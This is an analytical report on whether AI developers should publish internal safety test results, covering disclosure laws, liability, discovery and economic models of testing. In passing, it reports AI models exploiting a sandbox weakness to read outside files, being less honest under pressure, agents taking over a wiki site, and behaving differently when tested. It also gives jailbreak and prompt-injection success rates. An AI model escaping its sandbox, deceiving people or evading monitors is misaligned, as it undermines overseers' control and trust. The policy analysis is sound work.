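# Should AI developers publish their internal safety measurements? Regulatory compliance, liability and the evidence on transparency

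## What AI developers measure and what they publish

AI developers train AI models and offer them to users. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Before releasing a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone build a weapon, how often it gives harmful answers, and how easily a hostile user can get it to break its rules. After release, the developer monitors how people use the model. The recorded results, such as test scores, failure rates and counts of flagged conversations, are its safety measurements. Developers publish some of these and keep the rest private.

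How much to publish is partly a legal question. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose certain documents, and people who blame a chatbot for a death or an injury have begun to sue the company behind it. In such a lawsuit, the same test result could help either side, by showing that the developer took care or that it knew of a danger and released the model anyway.

### Kinds of safety measurement

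Developers test for dangerous abilities to find out how a model could be misused. Anthropic uses a threshold called CB-1, which a model meets if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. On its Transparency Hub, a public page of summary results, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored close to the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 on three automated tests related to this threshold. The company treats Sonnet 5.5 as having this ability and uses automated filters to detect and block requests for such help. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic relied on automated tests alone and omitted trials with human experts and participants, on the ground that the model is not at the frontier.

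To measure a harmful-answer rate, the developer collects requests that the model should turn down, records the replies, and grades each one, often with another AI model. Anthropic's election test for Haiku 5.5 used 300 harmful requests, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate ones. The model responded safely to every harmful request and refused 0.33% of the legitimate ones. The legitimate requests matter because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. These tests also become less useful as models approach perfect scores. In the system card for GPT-5, the document published with the model to report its tests, limits and safeguards, OpenAI wrote that its recent models handle its standard set of forbidden requests almost perfectly, so the set no longer gives a useful signal of small changes. Readers can learn very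 little from near-perfect scores about which of two models is safer.

Some safety tests measure how well a model resists an attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusals, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyberattack jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Such figures depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets and what job the model is doing. Anthropic publishes results for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read while working for someone else. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% of the time against Haiku 5.5. The 7.1% is an average over different jobs. The rate was 0.2% for coding and 24.4% when the model operated a computer through its screen, so the average greatly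 understates the risk for a customer who wants the model to operate a computer.

Developers monitor live conversations to measure what happens with real users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* (2025) put that at about 1.2 million people, based on the company's claim of 800 million weekly users. Some measurements fall between testing and monitoring. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took people's conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and used them to estimate how often the new model would misbehave in ordinary use. This is useful because a model may act differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Research and releases* index page lists a study of the gap between behaviour in safety evaluations and in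 production.

For a court, live monitoring differs from testing because a flagged conversation concerns a particular person, sometimes days or months before that person acts, while a test score only measures how often a type of failure occurs. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes such a case. OpenAI employees read descriptions of gun violence written by a user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, and urged the company to alert the police, but its leaders decided against it. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar allegedly killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Families of the victims have filed seven lawsuits. OpenAI says that under its present rules it would have referred the account.

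### Where the results appear

AI developers publish their safety measurements mainly in system cards. Anthropic (2026) commits to publishing a card or an addendum with each new model family, covering abilities, known limitations and safety test results. Cards and similar documents are very long and often contain unflattering findings. In its published assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside testing partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the closed-off environment it was working in, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. It also described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models.

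Published safety results do not cover every model, though. A 2026 forum post, *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, pointed out that OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day in March 2026 but published a system card only for Thinking. Its writers also believed that OpenAI had run no safety tests on Pro before release, but they had no inside access to the company, so that claim is less certain than the missing card.

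Public score pages are shorter and easier to read. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub*, opened in May 2025, let readers compare the company's models on four kinds of test: forbidden content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model obeys the right party when instructions conflict. System cards record results at launch, and OpenAI presented the hub as a way to keep sharing them afterwards, with periodic updates. It also said that the page held a subset of its text-based tests and offered only a "snapshot". OpenAI's current page for this purpose, *Deployment safety*, is an index of system cards and addenda. It is up to date, with entries from October 2026, but it has no scores, so anyone who wants to follow one test across several models must open each card.

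Anthropic's Transparency Hub, in the version dated October 2, 2026, contains scores and a short account of each model's training data and safeguards. Anthropic adds summaries as new models come out. It picks different topics for different models, which makes omissions harder to notice: the summary for Sonnet 5.5 covers political even-handedness and honesty, while the one for Haiku 5.5 covers election questions and models that act as agents. For chemical and biological weapons, the hub describes results in words ("close to", "the same as or higher than") and gives no figures. It includes some unfavorable results. Sonnet 5.5 stuck to what it believed under pressure less often than its predecessor, and Opus 5.5 scored slightly lower than Opus 5 on single requests that could reinforce disordered eating (95.64% against 96.89%, when accessed directly through Anthropic's programming interface).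 Anthropic refers readers to the full cards for everything else.

The hub also has a section of enforcement counts, which opened with figures for banned accounts, appeals, reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, and government requests for user data. An archived copy shows that Anthropic reported these by half-year. OpenAI plans something comparable, a Community Safety Report that is first due in early 2027 and will be updated every six months, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. Mint puts OpenAI's usual rate of referrals to the police at roughly 15 to 30 cases a year, whereas the French article *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* (2026) cites more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

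In a risk report, unlike in a card or score page, a developer uses its measurements to justify a judgement about whether it should go on building and selling its models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, gives it to its board, and submits it to outside review. In the August 2026 report, it raised its estimate of the risk that its models will act in ways it did not intend from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain.

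A frontier AI framework, by contrast, contains promises and methods, with few or no results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks used phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points where a company would have to act, so it is hard for an outsider to show that a developer broke a commitment. The scores measure written commitments, and a developer could well do more than it has written down.

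### Four ways a result leaves the company

Developers published most of the numbers above voluntarily, choosing what to release and when. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on September 16, 2026 with six reports of models behaving in unintended ways, is a recent attempt to limit that discretion. Any employee can flag an incident. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases have no deadline, and the company still decides which incidents to publish. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

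The law makes developers publish less than one might expect. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and, with each new model, a transparency report. Anthropic therefore keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and similar rules, separate from its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains a voluntary statement of what the company thinks best practice should be.

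Some safety information goes to governments but not to the public. Under SB 53, developers submit quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that neither regime specifies which facts about internal use a developer must disclose or make public. They favour publishing high-level summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted auditors. They argue that details of monitoring systems could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them, and that news that a company has moved much of its computing power to internal research could push rivals to do the same. They acknowledge that a regulator may still react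 badly to what a developer discloses in confidence.

The remaining way this information becomes public is involuntary, through a leak or a lawsuit. In early September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki site in the spring, and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* in The Business Times. The reporting framework followed within weeks. The internal argument over Van Rootselaar's account also reached the public through the press. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI over the shooting and wants the company to release the conversation logs, among other demands.

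### Liability and discovery

Most of the lawsuits are based on negligence, so the plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care, failed to meet it, and thereby caused the injury. Safety measurements help a jury decide whether the developer met that duty, including what it could foresee and whether its response was reasonable.

Under strict liability, a company that sells a defective product can owe compensation even if it took every sensible precaution. In practice, strict liability can resemble negligence, because many US courts judge whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, and test results are relevant to that. Plaintiffs and developers dispute whether a chatbot counts as a product at all.

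Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, to punish the defendant. The standard varies between US states, but it generally requires something worse than carelessness, such as knowingly disregarding a serious risk. Internal records can hurt a developer most on this question, because a memo showing that staff measured a danger and managers ignored it comes close to proving what the plaintiff needs to prove.

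Discovery is the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side can demand the other's relevant records and question its employees under oath. Confidential exchanges with lawyers for the purpose of legal advice are exempt, but ordinary test results are not, and a company that destroys records once it can foresee a suit risks penalties from the court. Withholding a result from publication therefore does not keep it out of court. Filing it confidentially with a regulator usually does not either, because the developer still holds its own copy, which a plaintiff can request unless a statute protects it. Judges often order the parties to keep such documents confidential, so opposing lawyers may see a record long before the public does, and the public may never see it.

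Keeping a bad safety result private gives a developer limited legal protection. It may stop some people from learning that they have grounds to sue, and it delays others. But the developer can be sure of keeping the result out of evidence only by never recording it, and then a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have run the test.

### Possible gains and losses

Publishing might pay for itself, because buyers, insurers and investors might favour developers with good published results, and disclosure might satisfy a regulator or persuade a jury that the company took reasonable care. Charnock and colleagues add that publication gives outsiders a record against which to check later claims, and that developers who expect scrutiny, or who want to look better than their rivals, may improve their practices. Outsiders may also find faults that the company missed, though the example they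 give relied on private access rather than publication. David Rein of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. Some of the benefits people credit to transparency may therefore be available through private inspection.

Publishing a failure rate also has drawbacks. Potential plaintiffs learn where to look and can show that the developer knew of the failures by that date. Competitors and attackers can read the figure too. Customers may misread it, particularly when the developer chose the test, and a developer that competes on a public score may train its model to raise that score. A developer that expects plaintiffs to use its own numbers may also run fewer tests or write less down. This would matter most for safety, because the push for openness would then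 leave everyone, including the developer, knowing less about the model than before.

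## Economic models of testing and disclosure under liability

A developer decides whether to run a safety test and whether to publish the result. Economists first studied only the publishing decision. They assumed that every firm already knows how good its product is, and concluded that firms will publish without being legally required to. This conclusion looked weaker once other economists let firms choose whether to find out how good their products are, and weaker again when legal scholars added lawsuits in which victims need evidence.

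### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in an article the same year, argued that firms cannot profit from hiding poor quality, because buyers take silence as a sign of it. Suppose that four developers sell chatbots that do the same job. Each has measured the harm its chatbot does to an average customer, and the results are $10, $20, $30 and $40. Customers bear this harm themselves, so they pay one dollar less for every dollar of harm they expect. They know the four results but not which developer got which.

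If nobody publishes, customers assume every developer has the average result, $25. The developer with the $10 result can then raise its price by $15 by publishing, and the developer with the $20 result can raise its price by $5. Once both have published, the average for the remaining two is $35, so the developer with the $30 result also gains $5 by publishing. Only the developer with the worst result is still silent, and customers can work out that its result is $40. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, disclosure laws would be unnecessary, and customers would have treated the missing system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro as a sign of poor results.

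### Why some firms stay silent

The argument that all but the worst developers will publish voluntarily assumes that publishing is free. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that when publishing has a cost, firms with poor results withhold them. Suppose customers of four developers face expected harm of $10, $20, $30 and $40 each, and publishing costs a developer $8 per customer because rivals learn from the details. If no one publishes, customers expect the average harm of $25, so the $10 developer gains $15 by publishing and does so. Customers then expect $30 from the remaining three, so the $20 developer gains $10 and also publishes. The $30 developer would gain only $5, less than the cost, so it stays silent, as does the $40 developer. Verrecchia's firms pay the same cost whatever their results, but a developer that fears lawsuits loses more by publishing a bad result, which gives plaintiffs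 more to use. The threat of lawsuits should therefore make weaker developers even more reluctant to publish.

Customers must also know that the firm has a result to hide. Ronald Dye explored what happens when they do not in 1985, and Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built the same doubt into a model of dangerous products. Add to the example four developers that have never tested their chatbots, and whose harm averages $25. Customers cannot distinguish an untested developer from one that is hiding something, so they expect the same harm from every silent firm:

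E(h | N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × (average harm of the firms hiding a result)

Here h is harm, E(h) is its average across all firms, N means that the firm has disclosed nothing, and q is the share of silent firms that have not tested. If the $30 and $40 developers stay silent, q is 4/6 and customers expect (4/6 × $25) + (2/6 × $35) = $28.33 of harm from a silent firm. The $30 developer now does better by saying nothing, so the unravelling stops halfway. Polinsky and Shavell write that such firms "ride on the coattails" of the untested ones. The untested firms are worse off, because customers expect $28.33 of harm from them when their true average is $25.

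AI customers can't always tell whether a developer has tested a model. With GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had left the model untested or had tested it and not published the results.

Some customers may infer nothing when a firm doesn't disclose safety information. *Products Liability, Signaling and Disclosure* models a market in which a small group of buyers always buy as if the product were very safe. These buyers raise the profits of both safe and less safe firms, and they weaken the incentive to disclose because they buy even from firms that disclose nothing. A firm with a safe product may also signal its safety through its price instead of disclosing it, even when disclosure would be better for society.

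### Whether to test at all

Doubt about who has tested also affects how many firms test. In the example with eight developers, an untested developer sells at a discount of $28.33, the harm that customers expect from a silent firm. A developer that tests has an equal chance of each of the four results. It publishes $10 or $20 and hides $30 or $40, so its average discount is $21.67 and testing is worth $6.67 per customer. If a law requires developers to publish whatever they find, customers know that a silent developer has not tested, and they expect $25 of harm from it. A developer that tests also has an average discount of $25, because it can no longer hide bad results, so it gains nothing by testing.

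Whether the lost tests are a loss to society depends on what they were for. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concludes that sellers who are free to hide bad results have too much incentive to investigate. In the example, every customer buys a chatbot whatever the tests find, and no developer changes its product, so the tests only move money to the developers that ran them. Yet a developer would pay up to $6.67 per customer for a test. Shavell calls such information mere foreknowledge and distinguishes it from information that can raise the value of the thing sold, as when a test leads to a repair. He concludes that the law should require sellers to disclose what they learn, but that buyers, such as a mining company that surveys land before bidding, may need to be free to keep silent for the investigation to be worthwhile.

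*Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* limits the result for sellers to cases where buyer and seller start out equally ignorant. If the seller knows more than the buyer before investigating, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome, and under some conditions voluntary disclosure is better. AI developers probably do know more than buyers at that stage, since they have trained and used the model before the formal safety tests are complete.

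Polinsky and Shavell reach a more mixed conclusion, because in their model a test result changes who buys. Each firm makes a different product and can pay to learn how harmful it is, at a cost that varies by firm. Customers value the product differently, and a customer should buy only if that value is at least the production cost plus the harm. A good result therefore attracts customers who would otherwise not have bought, and a bad result keeps others from a purchase they would regret. As in the example, firms test more when they can hide bad results, so voluntary disclosure gives customers more good results. Mandatory disclosure leads to less testing, but customers see every result and judge untested products correctly.

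Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, and Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which. They do expect firms to test too little under mandatory disclosure, because a firm pays the whole cost of a test while its customers keep part of the benefit. If demand is linear in price, the firm's gain from a test is half of society's gain.

This problem would disappear if the government could order the right amount of testing, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. US rules, for instance, require manufacturers to test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Mandatory disclosure also needs enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can at least sometimes discover whether a firm holds a result, because it can issue subpoenas and question people under oath. They doubt that a private auditor could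 do the same.

The model then adds liability. Under negligence, firms take reasonable care, so courts never hold them liable and the earlier conclusions stand. Under strict liability, customers recover their losses whatever the firm did, so they have no reason to look at test results, and it makes no difference whether the law requires disclosure. The results still affect prices, because a firm that finds its product is more harmful expects to pay more compensation and charges more. If customers can protect themselves, for instance by taking a drug only with meals, and lose compensation when they don't, they have a use for the results. A strictly liable firm then has a reason to publish even bad results, because careful customers suffer less harm and the firm pays less compensation.

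These results apply to AI only in part. In the model, the people harmed are customers, who can respond to a published result by not buying. The victims of a shooting or a cyberattack may have no dealings with the developer. The model also leaves out the use of test results as evidence in court. Under the model's negligence rule, the firm chooses how careful to be before it learns how harmful its product is, and judges measure its care without error, so an internal record cannot help either side prove anything.

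### Ignorance as a defence

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), by the US law professor Wendy Wagner, examines lawsuits by people who fell ill, often decades after contact with a chemical, with diseases such as cancer that have many possible causes. The plaintiff has to show that the product more likely than not caused the illness, and courts require some scientific research showing that the product can cause that kind of harm. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, probably nobody else will, and the plaintiff has no case. Wagner calls this protection from liability "immunity for ignorance".

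Science cannot provide some of the missing knowledge. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, a researcher would need about six million rodents. Other knowledge is missing only because nobody has paid for the study. Wagner objects that courts make the victim bear the consequences in both cases. She reports that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals then on the market, and partly blames the liability rules. The figure is consistent with her argument but does not prove it because, as she acknowledges, manufacturers also had weak commercial and regulatory reasons to test.

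She describes a matching "penalty for knowledge". A study that finds a hazard can give plaintiffs the evidence they lacked, while thorough testing does not reliably protect the manufacturer. Some states excuse a company that missed a danger despite doing state-of-the-art research, but others do not, and plaintiffs typically choose where to sue. Even in a favourable state, a jury may decide that the testing fell slightly short.

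Margaret Berger argued along similar lines that year in *Eliminating General Causation*, also on toxic products. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, cites her for the point that a self-interested company may rationally choose not to test its products and publish the results. Berger wanted courts to stop requiring plaintiffs to prove that a product can cause their type of illness, and instead to hold companies liable for failing to develop and share information about its risks. Wagner wanted courts to make manufacturers responsible for basic testing, and later went further in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), arguing that liability rules should make companies disclose what they know and investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

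How far this applies to AI depends on the harm. Wagner excludes injuries that appear at once or that clearly point to a single cause, because victims can prove those without the manufacturer's research. A family that blames a chatbot for a suicide may have the whole conversation, so it does not need the developer's test results to show what the chatbot wrote, though it still has to connect the conversation to the death. Victims of misuse are closer to Wagner's plaintiffs. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model.

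### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer can test a new model for a particular flaw. The test costs $1 million and finds a flaw with probability 0.2. Fixing the flaw costs $8 million, and leaving it in place causes $50 million of harm. If no record of the flaw exists, the victims win their lawsuit with probability 0.2. If a record exists, they win with probability 0.6, and punitive damages double the award to $100 million. The developer wants the lowest expected cost and has three options.

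- Not testing costs 0.2 × 0.2 × $50m = $2.0m.
- Testing, and fixing any flaw, costs $1m + 0.2 × $8m = $2.6m.
- Testing, and releasing the model with the flaw still in it, costs $1m + 0.2 × 0.6 × $100m = $13m.

The developer does best by not testing, but society would be better off if it tested, because testing and fixing would cost $2.6 million and avoid $10 million of expected harm (0.2 × $50m). Without testing, victims suffer $10 million of harm on average and recover $2 million.

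Either a modest penalty or a modest market reward changes the answer. The penalty could be $1 million for failing to test. With the market reward, the test finds no flaw with probability 0.8, and the developer then publishes the clean result and earns $2 million from extra sales.

| Developer's choice | Cost with no extra incentive | Cost with a $1m penalty for not testing | Cost when a published clean result earns $2m |
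|---|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $2.0m | $3.0m | $2.0m |
| Test and fix any flaw | $2.6m | $2.6m | $1.0m |
| Test and release unfixed | $13.0m | $13.0m | $11.4m |

In both cases testing and fixing becomes the cheapest choice. Any penalty above $0.6 million would be enough, as would any reward above $0.75 million. But a duty to publish bad results can undo the effect of the reward. If the developer must also announce every flaw it finds, including those it has fixed, each announcement may cost it sales. If it loses more than $5 million each time, testing and fixing again costs more than $2.0 million, and the developer goes back to not testing. Polinsky and Shavell warn about mandatory disclosure for the same reason.

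Courts could also lead the developer to test by making it riskier not to. The developer will test if victims without a record win more than 26% of the time, instead of 20%. Negligence law offers some ways to do this. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, so a developer that skips a test its rivals routinely run gives plaintiffs an argument. Courts can also find a practice negligent when most of an industry follows it. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that sailed without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Negligence is hardest to argue for new dangers, which have no standard test.

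The record matters less in this example than Wagner's "penalty for knowledge" might suggest. If it had no effect in court, victims would win 20% of the time with or without it and would never receive punitive damages. Releasing the model with its flaw would then cost $3.0 million, and the developer would still choose not to test, because victims without a record seldom win.

Records matter much more when a repair is expensive. If the fix cost $40 million, testing and fixing would cost $9 million on average, and the developer would test only if the penalty were more than $7 million. If the record had no legal effect, a penalty of just over $1 million would be enough to make the developer test, but it would then release the model unfixed. Legal protection for records could therefore produce more testing and fewer repairs. Expensive repairs are a realistic assumption for AI. According to Anthropic's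 published figures, prompt injection still works fairly often against models that operate a computer through its screen, so a developer can know about a weakness without having a complete fix.

Kierans and colleagues believe that transparency lowers a responsible developer's legal exposure. They cite research on nuclear operators, based on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thoroughly documenting how a company manages risk could significantly reduce its liability. That evidence concerns well-run programmes in a heavily regulated industry. It fits a developer that has tested its system and fixed the flaws it found. That developer's records may also help if someone sues over a different flaw. But a developer decides whether to test before it knows what it will find, and a record of a flaw it cannot afford to repair is much less useful to it.

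### Ramakrishnan on liability and ignorance

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, defends negligence as the main liability rule for advanced AI, but he thinks any liability rule will discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. He argues that even if nobody can sue, a company has reasons not to look for dangers in its product, because finding one may lose it customers and attract scrutiny. Lawsuits add another reason, because the records of an investigation can help plaintiffs prove that the product caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk.

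Liability can discourage the makers of any dangerous product from looking for risks, but Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for AI. Makers of cars, chemicals and household goods also face regulators who can order tests, recalls or disclosure, whereas AI developers face no comparable regime. He notes that California and New York now require some safety protocols, but he regards the present rules as weak. He also worries that most of the expertise on advanced AI is inside the companies building it, and that some of the gravest dangers, such as models escaping human control, are still poorly understood. Society therefore relies on these companies to discover the risks, even though the main body of law that applies to them discourages them from looking.

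Ramakrishnan supports this with economic reasoning and the history of toxic products, but he does not measure how much testing AI developers have avoided. He also cautions against assuming that developers act only out of self-interest. They already publish system cards and risk reports, which suggests that they have other motives or that testing benefits them in ways the worked example omits, such as by improving the product. The incentive may affect which tests a company chooses more than whether it tests at all. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because skipped tests leave no trace.

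Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, so evidence of carelessness should harm the developer less. Shavell argued in 1992 that strict liability would lead firms to gather the right amount of information about risk. Wagner objected that he had wrongly assumed victims could get their evidence elsewhere. Ramakrishnan raises similar objections. A record of what the developer knew would still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. And since plaintiffs would have to prove little more than that the product caused the harm, evidence of causation would become more valuable to them, giving the developer a stronger reason not to create it.

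In the worked example, the outcome depends on why victims had been losing. If they usually lost because they could not prove carelessness, strict liability might raise their chance of winning without a record from 20% to well over 26%, and the developer would test. If they lost because they could not prove causation, their chance might rise only to 25%, and not testing would still be the cheapest option, at $2.5 million.

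Ramakrishnan's example concerns the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can run the model privately, so the victims of a cyberattack will struggle to show which model the attacker used. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers and sold access, its logs might have shown this. The requirement to prove causation therefore rewards the riskier form of release under either liability rule. Under negligence, the developer must weigh that reward against the chance that a jury will find the release careless, but under strict liability nothing offsets it.

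Very large harms raise a related problem because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among increasingly expensive safety programmes.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
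| Basic | $10m | 1% | $60m | $2,010m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $75m | $1,050m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $205m | $400m |

Under strict liability the developer picks the basic programme, because it can never lose more than $5 billion, and a 1% chance of losing that much is an expected loss of only $50 million. Society would be best off with the comprehensive programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better, since a developer that takes more care has a better chance of escaping liability. On his figures, the improvement is limited. A developer that was certain a court would excuse it might spend $50 million on the advanced programme to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, but it would not spend $200 million. His point about company politics may be more persuasive. Under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its leaders that thorough testing offers some protection in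 court, which they mostly cannot do under strict liability.

### The case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor who specialises in AI governance, thinks frontier developers should pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. His paper *Your AI Breaks It?* compares building these systems with blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which the law already treats as abnormally dangerous. His central argument is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the full cost, and that liability would make them bear it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, he defends this approach against an earlier article by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which gives liability a supporting role behind regulation.

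According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his work, Weil thinks the main weaknesses of current US law are its requirement of provable negligence and its limits on punitive damages. A plaintiff in a negligence case usually has to identify a reasonable precaution that the defendant failed to take. Weil argues that some dangerous behaviour will emerge in ways that science cannot yet predict or prevent, so no such precaution will exist, and the developer will escape liability even though its decision to build the system created the risk.

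To deal with catastrophes too large to compensate, Gabriel Weil would change when courts award punitive damages. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he proposed letting people sue over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". A developer would pay extra for a smaller disaster that could easily have been far worse, because nobody could collect damages after the worst case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds compulsory insurance and suggests putting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. By February 2026 he was proposing insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous abilities, according to *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of his talk there. A LawAI blog post adds that liability does not require society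 to agree beforehand on how dangerous AI is, since courts assign responsibility after people have been injured.

Ramakrishnan replies that Weil underestimates negligence law. He argues that a court can treat the release of a dangerous model as careless in itself, without identifying a missing safeguard, as courts have done with other products. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Judges sometimes refuse to second-guess a risky activity such as driving because social norms accept it, but no norm accepts the release of an AI system that might turn dangerous in unpredictable ways. He also doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer that argued nobody could have prevented the harm, and thinks this defence would invite punitive damages.

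He found no case in which a developer had tried it. Developers have argued instead that they took reasonable precautions, and OpenAI has cited its public safety scorecard in one such defence. This suggests that strict liability would give developers less reason to publish than they have now, a consequence neither scholar dwells on. Evidence of careful testing has legal value only if care is relevant to the case, and under strict liability a good published record would help a developer mainly by keeping punitive damages down.

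Weil's version of punitive damages might make up for this. These damages would depend on the size of the risk the developer created, so the award could double whether or not a record existed. In the worked example, not testing would then cost 0.2 × 0.2 × $100m = $4.0 million, while testing and fixing would cost $2.6 million. The developer would therefore test, but it would still have little reason to publish the results.

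### Negligence suits as a source of information

Negligence suits also bring company records to light, an effect the models above leave out. Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argued in 2022 that this is an advantage of negligence over strict liability. Plaintiffs who must prove fault have to investigate how the company weighed risks, which precautions it considered and what its staff said internally, which they have less reason to do under strict liability. Publicity about a company's conduct can also hurt it more than the damages do. Ramakrishnan cites several empirical studies on that point, along with a 2016 study by Conor Dwyer Reynolds, which found that investigations by lawyers in private suits had directly helped start car recalls.

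Ramakrishnan accepts some of this but would still make it easier for certain plaintiffs to win. When a model has plainly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide, he would let the case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness. He thinks it unfair to make someone with a strong claim pay for an investigation just because it would benefit the public. He also expects plaintiffs to investigate anyway, since proof of bad conduct increases the award. He notes that early suits against OpenAI already contain detailed allegations about rushed safety testing.

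The benefit Jacob and Shapira describe is hard to separate from the problem Wagner and Ramakrishnan describe. Plaintiffs can find only what the company wrote down, and each case that depends on an internal memo gives other companies a reason to write fewer. Reynolds's study shows that lawsuits can expose dangers, but because it covers recalls, it cannot measure how many tests manufacturers skipped for fear of being sued. In 1997, Wagner found no systematic study, empirical or legal, of how liability rules affect testing for long-term harms.

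## What buyers, insurers and investors pay for published safety results

In the worked example above, the developer tested its model and fixed the flaws once a clean published result brought in more than $0.75 million in extra sales. Few researchers have tried to measure whether AI developers can earn a reward like that. The most direct study counts downloads of free models. Most of the other evidence concerns privacy, product quality or trust in AI and applies to safety results only by analogy.

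### Documentation and downloads

Hugging Face is a website where developers share models that anyone can download. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) counted 74,970 models there in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, but they accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The people behind a popular model have more reason to write a card, so this doesn't show that cards attract users.

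Liang and colleagues therefore tested whether adding cards increased downloads. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards of about 600 words on average for 42 models that ranked among the 5,000 most downloaded but had no card, or one of 100 words or fewer. The team uploaded 26 of the new cards in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later, then compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. They also tracked 92 similar models whose cards they left alone, to separate the effect of the cards from general changes in traffic.

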